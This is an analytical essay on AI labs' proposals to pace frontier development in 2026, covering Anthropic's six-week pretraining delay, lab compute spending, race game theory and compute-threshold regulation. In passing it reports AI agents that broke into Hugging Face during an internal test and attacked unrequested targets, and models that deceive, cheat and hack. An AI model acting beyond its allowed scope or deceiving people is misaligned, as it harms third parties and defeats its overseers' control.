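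Employees were raising the same concern. The phrase "pacing the frontier" in Amodei's September essay links to an employees' letter of that name. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving and said, "Neither company is acting responsibly". Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had quit shortly before and warned that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at over 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

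Four days later, on September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast to develop AI. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and attacked targets nobody had asked them to. Those agents did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the whole internet.

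Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers had something to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

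His plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a similar agreement with countries such as China. Despite the essay's urgency, Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders check what a lab is doing but doesn't require the lab to train models later or on fewer chips.

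The replies were warm but contained similarly few commitments. Altman agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and shared a July interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and connected it to his own July proposal for an industry standards body that would test frontier models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. In these replies, none of them said when or by how much his own lab would slow down.

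The second and third steps also needed governments to act, and the US government was unwilling. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on September 8 that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Some critics doubted that the labs wanted rules at all. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts.

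### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic went further on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would have to copy to steal the model. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

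UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving Claude's abilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were moving. Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems and was training sensitive models on isolated clusters. It also adopted a rule against using a model for research on making AI more capable in the first 14 days after training it, though safety and security work is allowed. Amodei warned that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

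Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people, but they didn't announce a matching delay.

The main restraints of these months were as follows.

| Announced | What stopped | For how long | What went on | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Preparation of Astra, released September 3 | OpenAI's own account |
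| August | OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Preparation of Astra | OpenAI's own account |
| Late September | OpenAI's training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Unclear | Releases of Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in November | OpenAI's own account |
| September 28 | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date known | The same November releases | OpenAI's own account |
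| November 30 | Pre-training of Anthropic's next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller research runs and sales of current models | Anthropic's own account |
| November 30 | Use of each new Claude model for capability research | First 14 days after training | Safety and security work with the new model | Anthropic's own account |

Anthropic has at least made outside checks possible. Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators had started work at the company, and their role includes checking that it keeps its commitments. Someone with an employee's access could probably see whether a very large training run had started. METR can't have confirmed the delay in its published assessment of Anthropic, because the data it used ended on October 29.

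It would be harder to confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November. Large projects often slip, and a company that was late anyway could present the slip as caution. But Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 already disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so this is better evidence than an essay. The two documents may not describe the same delay, but if they do, Anthropic decided on it well before the essay.

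### What six weeks is worth

METR measured a pace of progress at Anthropic 1.9 times the pace before October 2025. At the new pace, six weeks produce about as much progress as 11 weeks did before, or 9 to 17 weeks across METR's range. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of every year, its average pace would still be about 1.7 times the old one (1.9 × 46/52). To return to the old pace, it would have to lose almost 25 weeks a year.

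AISI found that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete doubled every 4.7 months up to February 2026. If that trend continues, a six-week delay would make the longest hacking tasks a lab's model can complete about 18% shorter than they would have been on the same date without the delay. If hacking ability is now improving twice as fast, they would be about a third shorter.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that all work at the lab stops. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some, but not all, of the lost time.

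The delay is in effect a very short version of a pause that stops only large training runs, so a small overhang builds up. Suppose Anthropic's compute keeps growing fourfold a year while its methods become three times as efficient. Over six weeks, the two together give:

4^(6/52) × 3^(6/52) ≈ 1.33

The January run could then have about a third more effective compute than a November run. Under the scaling laws for pre-training, this would cut the model's reducible error by an extra 4% or 5%. The next Claude would arrive later but be slightly more capable, if Anthropic used the additional chips and newer methods for the run.

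Six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September before models reach critical levels. He feared that a swarm could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months, which would be between March and September 2027. If the new model takes four to eight months to train, it will be finished within that period with or without the delay.

A lab that delays could lose more ground to its competitors than the time gained suggests. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports Amodei's point that only a few months often separate the leading American labs. A lab that is three months ahead would give up nearly half its lead by waiting six weeks, and if no other lab waits, the frontier will hardly slow down.

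The Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság argues in *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* that the delay could please Anthropic's shareholders, since slower development would let the company concentrate on earning money from the models it already has. This is plausible in the short run, because Anthropic has more demand than it can serve and could use some of the chips reserved for pre-training to serve paying customers. The company hasn't disclosed what it is doing with those chips.

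The changes that came with the delay may matter more than the delay itself. If more than 100 engineers stay on alignment and security after January, Anthropic will have shifted part of its research effort for much longer than six weeks. The 14-day rule also applies to every new model. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October, or roughly one every 40 days. At that rate, its capability researchers would work without the newest model about a third of the time. They would still have the previous one, so the loss depends on how much more each new model helps them.

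### What continued

Labs kept releasing models through the autumn. Besides OpenAI's two models, Google released Gemini Neon, which several early users thought handled some problems better than any rival. By late November people were also using Claude Fable 5.2, a successor to Anthropic's September release, Fable 5.1. Mowshowitz reported that in the same weeks a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. A delay in pre-training doesn't prevent such releases or results, because a lab can keep improving an existing model with reinforcement learning and more inference compute.

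Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. It raised $81.3 billion, about twice what it was spending on compute per year. UA.News and KTVU both call the offering the largest ever. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts SpaceX's June offering at $86 billion, so either Anthropic's was the second largest or the two totals count different things.

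Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

The company's own accounts agree with that estimate. Compute expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, and subtracting the $8.95 billion for the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter. Using the revenue per dollar of compute that Tom's Hardware reports for the second quarter, one can also split the first half:

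| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic's compute bill rose by about 75% in one quarter, while its revenue rose by 47%. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue had previously grown faster. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) attributes the company's third-quarter operating loss to about $5 billion of short-term compute.

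If Anthropic incurred all of that $5 billion within the quarter, about half its compute spending came from deals it could make quickly. The usual explanation, that today's chips reflect decisions made 12 to 18 months ago, wouldn't apply to that half. But about four-fifths of the quarter had passed when Amodei published his September essay, so the third-quarter figures show how fast Anthropic was expanding while its agents' break-ins were coming to light, but very little about whether it changed course afterwards. The fourth-quarter accounts will show much more about that.

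Serving customers doesn't in itself make models more capable, so the charge that the labs are ignoring their own warnings depends mainly on the research part of this spending. In Anthropic's case, that part grew almost fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving paying customers slightly more than doubled:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
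| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |

Training, research and internal use rose from roughly half of compute spending to two-thirds. They accounted for about 70% of the increase, and customer demand accounted for less than a third. The filing doesn't separate work on making Claude more capable from work on making it safer.

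If the same two-thirds share held in the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion that quarter on research, training and internal use, or around $3 billion every six weeks. Only part of that $3 billion would have gone to the postponed pre-training, since labs use most of their research compute for experiments, and the experiments are continuing.

There is no comparable breakdown for OpenAI. Nothing in its cash flow suggests that the pauses reduced the $50 billion it had planned to spend on compute in 2026. Világgazdaság cites a report by The Information that OpenAI may spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year, a shortfall about 80% larger than it had forecast. But two weeks without one kind of training would hardly show in a figure that large, and OpenAI pays for most of its rented chips whether or not it trains on them.

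Anthropic's commitments also kept growing into November. Its amended filing of November 2 lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute. The New York Times had counted up to $807 billion from the filing a week earlier, though the two totals may not cover the same contracts. Some of the agreements are conditional. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than two and a half times Anthropic's annualized spending on all compute in the third quarter.

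## Whether continuing contradicts the warnings

Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks while signing contracts for far more compute than it uses today. Many critics see a contradiction in this. Their charge has three premises:

1. The heads of the leading labs believe that more capable AI may kill everyone.
2. Their labs make more capable AI arrive sooner.
3. Someone who believes a technology may kill everyone shouldn't hasten it.

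Anthropic staff support the first premise. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, as writing that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that senior employees generally worry more than junior ones. On the second premise, Amodei conceded in November that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

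Most defences therefore target the third premise, which is too strong because it leaves out what happens if a lab stops. Suppose a lab head puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% if his lab continues and 30% if it closes. A 25% risk is appalling, but closing would raise it. The charge holds only if stopping would make the world safer, and by enough to outweigh the drawbacks.

### Rivals would build it anyway

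Suppose two labs each choose whether to pace or race. The chance of disaster is 5% if both pace, 30% if one races and 50% if both do. A disaster is worth 0 to each lab. If there is no disaster, a lab gets 60 points for finishing level with its rival, 70 for finishing ahead and 30 for finishing behind. Multiplying each value by the chance of avoiding disaster gives these payoffs, with lab A's first:

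| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 57, 57 | 21, 49 |
| **A races** | 49, 21 | 30, 30 |

Both labs most prefer that they both pace. But if lab A expects lab B to race, A gets 30 by racing and 21 by pacing alone. A should pace only if it thinks B is at least 53% likely to pace too. So a lab head can sincerely believe that a race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, want everyone to slow down, and still race.

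Now suppose each lab minds losing less, so that finishing behind is worth 50 points instead of 30:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 57, 57 | 35, 49 |
| **A races** | 49, 35 | 30, 30 |

A now does better by pacing, whatever B does. The danger is the same, and only A's view of a rival's victory has changed. A higher chance of disaster can have the same effect. With the original values, if the chance of disaster when both labs race were 70%, A would get 18 by racing and 21 by stopping alone.

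Someone who cared only about avoiding disaster would hold back here whatever the rival did, since holding back cuts the risk from 50% to 30% even if the rival races. A lab head who races out of fear of a rival has to think that the rival's success would be quite bad, or that holding back would hardly reduce the danger.

Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argued that the two leading labs aren't trapped. He told Amodei and Altman that they were the frontier and could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence. He supported their slowing down if their unreleased models scared them, but said they should stop pretending to need anyone's permission.

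Sacks is right that either lab could slow down alone without a new law. In the first table, though, slowing alone gives the worst payoff. Agreeing to slow down together would avoid that, but UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that a pact between competitors might count as collusion, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be legal.

Sacks also called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly, which looked doubtful by November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google had released four frontier models since mid-October and said the latest ranked first on an index of coding agents. A pact between the two labs would have left out at least one serious rival.

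### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

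A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. A team gets 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which of them succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting another team win. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway and now does so with a riskier AI. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives s = µ/(en), so:

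chance of disaster = 1 − µ/(en)

The chance is zero if µ is larger than en. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own capability and where they know everyone's. For µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
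| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, but it reduces the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take safety risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. Teams without this knowledge all take the same moderate risk, but a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take bigger risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front.

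Racing also hurts the teams themselves. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge, each team wins half the time, and the winner's AI is safe half the time, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. It would be 0.5 if both took full precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives the general formula for this payoff and describes the result as a race to the bottom on safety.

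The model leaves out debt, data center leases, government intervention and any earnings before the finish. Its teams also choose their safety level only once and can't respond to one another. Debt and leases matter because they can remove the incentive to cooperate. Suppose, in the first payoff table, that a lab that paces loses 10 points to rent on chips it no longer needs for its next model. Each lab then gets 47 if both pace, but 49 if it races while the other paces. Racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, although both labs would still prefer joint pacing to the 30 points each gets if both race.

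Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments, so in principle it could have to pay for compute it doesn't use. In late 2026 this cost was probably small, because customers would have taken the spare compute, but it would be much larger if there were a glut of compute.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for a lab to race: it gives less weight to the future, others bear part of the risk it creates, and it wants to win the contest. Only the third requires a rival, so a lab with no competitors might still go too fast for the other two reasons. The argument that "rivals would build it anyway" does not justify going too fast for those reasons.

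### When pacing pays

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the assumption that labs choose only once. The two firms in their model can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, g, more slowly than the capability of a firm that races. Whenever the best model's capability exceeds safety knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

In the simplest version, that risk is a constant rate, λ. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. What the firms do in equilibrium depends on λ:

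| Risk of disaster | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, and no permanent joint pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, and no permanent joint race |

If safety improves half as fast as a racing firm advances (g = 0.5), with α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Between those limits, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced.

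In this model, severe danger makes restraint profitable for both firms, even though they count only their own lost profits. Pacing would be easier still if they cared about anyone else's losses. This result is awkward for labs that call the danger severe but say competition forces them to race. A lab head who thinks the danger is great could reply that his rivals don't agree. That was plausible in 2023, but less so after the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay.

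Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide a new internal model for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge instead increases the danger, but the teams in that model can't punish one another for speeding up. Real labs can, so embedded evaluators would probably do more good than harm if they can tell other labs when one breaks a promise.

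### A careful lab can improve the others

Amodei's main defence of Anthropic is that it makes the whole industry safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in those practices. He says Anthropic's record supports the strategy, despite many mistakes.

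There is some evidence that Anthropic's commitments influence others. OpenAI promised to match its commitment on embedded evaluators within days, and Amodei notes that the White House accord of September advocated similar steps. But this influence is hard to separate from the general trend, and several labs, including Anthropic, have weakened their commitments to pause.

A careful newcomer also adds a competitor. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with no knowledge and an enmity of 1, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The newcomer would have to reduce enmity among all the teams by a third to bring the chance back to 50%. In the model, a more careful team is also slower and so wins less often, which means the newcomer may not be in the lead when its caution would matter.

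Another problem is that every lab can believe it is the careful one. Suppose each of two labs thinks its own AI would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's a 30% chance. Each then has an altruistic-sounding reason to hurry, but at most one can be right that it is safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a problem like this the "Saviour's Trap". Outsiders could check these beliefs by comparing the labs' safety work, but the best grade any lab got in the Future of Life Institute's index was a C+.

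### Safety research needs frontier models

This defence builds on the point in Amodei's September essay that alignment researchers learn little from weak models. But in the same essay, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which undermines this as a reason to train the next model soon. If so, safety researchers already have plenty to study, and a stronger model would mainly add new dangers.

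The best reply is that lessons from today's models may not apply to later ones, so researchers need to see each new generation before the world depends on it. That is a good reason to train somewhat stronger models eventually, in small steps and with enough time to study each. It doesn't justify going as fast as competition requires, or selling each model widely. OpenAI's overhang argument for starting early doesn't justify these either, and OpenAI undercuts that argument by pushing for more chips.

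### Democracies must stay ahead of China

Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that he calls a six-week delay "very substantial". Freedom Bunker quotes his estimate that the best American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American lab waited six weeks, they would lose roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

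Trump made a simpler version of the argument in September, when he told reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Asianet Newsable. But a country wouldn't win by building a system that nobody can control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for alignment, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety, and encourage secrecy. It also warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control because they thought falling behind would be worse.

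The argument from China justifies keeping some American lead better than it justifies American labs racing one another. Anthropic's closest competitors are also American and are within a few months of it. If these labs all slowed down equally, they would lose time to China but not to each other, and export controls on chips, which Amodei supports, could protect some of the American lead. A lead also helps safety only if the leader is willing to use part of it to slow down.

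### The benefits justify some risk

In September, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows the harm a delay can do. Slowing AI down could lead to a great many deaths.

Whether this argument rules out a delay depends on how much risk the delay would remove. Suppose faster medical progress would save 40 million lives a year. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so each percentage point of risk is equivalent to 80 million deaths. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. If Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is right that the chance is over 10%, removing a twentieth of the risk would be enough to justify the delay, even ignoring future generations.

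The calculation supports a limited delay mainly if researchers use it to make AI safer. It also leaves out consent. Coxon accused both of his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Most of the people at risk have had no say, although Amodei himself wrote that society must have one.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, opposes any slowdown. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes a Guardian report of his advice to "run as fast as you can". He said companies should hold back products until they know the products are safe, and that this needs no new regulation. UA.News points out that Nvidia profits from building AI infrastructure, so fewer new models would mean fewer orders.

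Huang's interest doesn't make him wrong, and a lab can hold back a product without a law. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and delaying a model's release doesn't address dangers that arise while a lab trains it, tests it or uses it to build the next one. Huang himself said in 2023, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, that no AI should be able to learn "without a human in the loop", which is close to the limit on self-improvement that Amodei wants Congress to impose.

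### Other explanations of the warnings

So far the defences take the labs' fear as real. Critics have offered other explanations, and each predicts different conduct:

| Explanation | Conduct that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| Marketing | Warnings fade when they put off investors or customers, and internal documents show much less fear |
| Hampering competitors | Lobbyists seek rules that burden newcomers most, and fight liability and stricter state laws |
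| Ordinary business caution | The lab restrains products that could get it sued, but not its internal research |
| Self-deception | The lab loosens its stopping conditions whenever it gets close to meeting them |
| Sincere fear | The lab accepts costly restraint that outsiders can verify, including on work customers never see |

The argument that the warnings are marketing relies largely on timing. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that his September essay came ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and his November essay came eleven days after the company's stock market listing.

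Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic rarely goes long without a release or a financing event. Tech Trenches mentions four between September and November: Opus 5.5, the public prospectus, Fable 5.2 and the listing. About 77% of the days in those three months fell within eleven days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have looked well timed too.

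Garrison Lovely raised a better objection to the claim that extinction warnings are marketing in The Obsolete Newsletter in 2024. He argued that if such warnings sold products, more technology companies would use them, but the heads of Amazon, Meta and Nvidia played down the danger. This doesn't fully answer the claim, since those companies were already rich, while OpenAI and Anthropic needed billions from outside investors. One commenter thought Altman's record was consistent with stressing the danger to win support for OpenAI, then no longer stressing it when safety became less profitable. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed his early warnings.

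Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the 2008 housing crash, called the September appeals self-serving. He said that slowing down benefits incumbents as "competition is coming up fast", that talk of danger is useful hype before a stock offering, and that a slowdown could hide weakening growth. Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, but the company disclosed this in its accounts, so the essays could have done little to hide it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked Amodei for having said in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release openly. That warning now looks premature, but this is little evidence against warnings about much stronger models.

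Sacks suspects the labs' appeals are a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. His proposed test is whether the labs slow down without demanding their preferred rules. He said doing so would earn them goodwill, while refusing would show that their appeals were a bid for capture or an election stunt. The test can't distinguish those motives from sincerity, because a sincere lab in the first payoff table would also refuse to slow down alone. The rules a lab lobbies for are better evidence of its motives.

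Anthropic's record on that test is mixed. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. It would have overridden some state rules on disclosing risks, reporting incidents and using outside evaluators. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. After critics objected, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws. In November, Amodei said that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm. If Anthropic's lobbyists push for that position in 2027, the charge of capture will look much weaker.

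The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge for another reason. According to UA.News, he argues that companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, while a wary public is watching the AI debate. Public scrutiny makes capture harder, but the leaked bill shows that some of the drafting happened in private.

Ordinary business caution could explain much of the restraint so far. Sacks pointed out that a lab whose model enables a damaging cyberattack could face huge product-liability claims, and that customers want predictable models anyway. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that an endless spending race may be a poor sales pitch. Anthropic's delay also helps protect the next model's weights, which are its own property. The rule against using a new model for capability research in its first 14 days is harder to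 explain this way, since no customer would notice or sue if the rule didn't exist.

Self-deception is the hardest explanation to test, because someone who deceives himself is also sincere. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A lab could guard against fooling itself by stating in advance which results would make it stop. Anthropic's pledge to pause did something like this, but the company withdrew it before it became hard to keep. One would expect this from a lab that was deceiving itself, but also from one that had honestly concluded that pausing alone was useless.

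The best evidence that the warnings are sincere is probably what insiders say and do. Coxon insisted that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and gave up his job. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed. Both men could be sincere, since they disagree mainly about whether a worried person does more good inside the company. But their sincerity doesn't show that the executives who sign the chip contracts feel the same, though Marks says senior people are the most worried.

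Anthropic has also made some sacrifices. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February to June, and that Amodei thought the delay had probably given up much of a lead of several months. The company has since held back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the delay in pre-training or the 14-day rule. Anthropic could address this by letting its evaluators publish the date pre-training starts and a log of which jobs used each new model during its first two weeks.

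## Whether limiting compute would slow the dangerous gains

Compute is probably the easiest part of AI development for a government to limit. A new training method can spread through a conversation, and the largest openly available models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. But a cluster of 100,000 chips needs a large building and a lot of electricity. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the memory and machines those factories need. Most AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centers, so inspectors could count it.

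Barnett also argues that training is much easier to restrain than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can then run it. A government has to watch only large sites to prevent the training, but may have to watch every small cluster once the model exists.

### Four kinds of limit

A government could limit the chips a lab has, the size of its training runs, the compute it uses for capability research, or the capabilities of its models, regardless of how much compute they took to develop.

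| Limit on | What inspectors would check | What a lab could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips a lab owns or rents | Sales, leases and power use | Move chips from customers to research |
| Size of a training run | Operations used by each job | Use better methods and more inference |
| Compute for capability research | The purpose of each job | Label capability work as safety work |
| Capability | Test results | Build abilities that the tests miss |

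A limit on chips is the easiest to check but the least precise. Even a chip fleet much smaller than OpenAI's could train a very strong model. A limit on training runs is more precise, but models can get much better at hacking and persuasion without a larger run.

A limit on capability research would cover experiments and AI research assistants as well as the final training run. Inspectors would also have to judge what each job is for, because the same coding assistant might be used to improve both safety tests and training methods.

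OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) already suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. It also proposed an international authority to inspect projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute.

### Compute thresholds in existing law

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but they don't cap it. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶, according to a critic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). At 30% utilization, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,000 H100s, and reaching 10²⁶ takes about 20,000. Grok 4's training used five times the higher threshold.

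Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued for such thresholds in 2024. The most capable language models had consistently used the most compute, so a threshold could identify the few that needed testing and spare other developers the paperwork. It was meant as a first filter, since a model above it might be harmless, and the article said compute alone shouldn't decide whether a developer could release a model.

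In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that this filter may quickly become outdated. A system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it, and the training total includes neither. They would regulate the large companies that build the most powerful systems, much as American law regulates banks and insurers.

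Anthropic combined the two approaches in a framework it published in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wanted to eventually move to capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time.

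The critic in Hot Air objects that a sample bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover much smaller companies, because it sets its compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use. That objection would be fair if compute were the only test, but the bill would exempt most small companies if it kept the revenue and spending tests in the June framework.

### The proposals of November 30

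In his November essay, Amodei outlined five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Only the last two would directly slow a lab that passed its tests.

UA.News reports that Amodei considered two options for pacing AI development. The law could limit the compute companies devote to expanding capabilities, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. He prefers the capability thresholds and would let a qualified agency set them. Hot Air reports that the agency could block a model even if it posed no imminent risk, which goes further than the draft bill leaked in October.

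A good argument for this preference is that a compute cap would hold back a lab with excellent safeguards as much as a reckless one, while a capability threshold rewards the lab that makes its model safe. The preference also suits Anthropic, because a tight cap on capability research could leave it paying for chips it couldn't use as planned.

The main weakness of capability thresholds is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Scaling laws don't show which abilities a planned model will have, so an agency might discover that a model is too dangerous only after training. The agency could then order the lab to delete it, but Barnett points out that training creates many copies and that nobody has a reliable way to prove they are all gone. The tests can also be inconclusive, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause.

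The speed limit would instead make a lab wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The agency could lengthen the wait considerably, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days.

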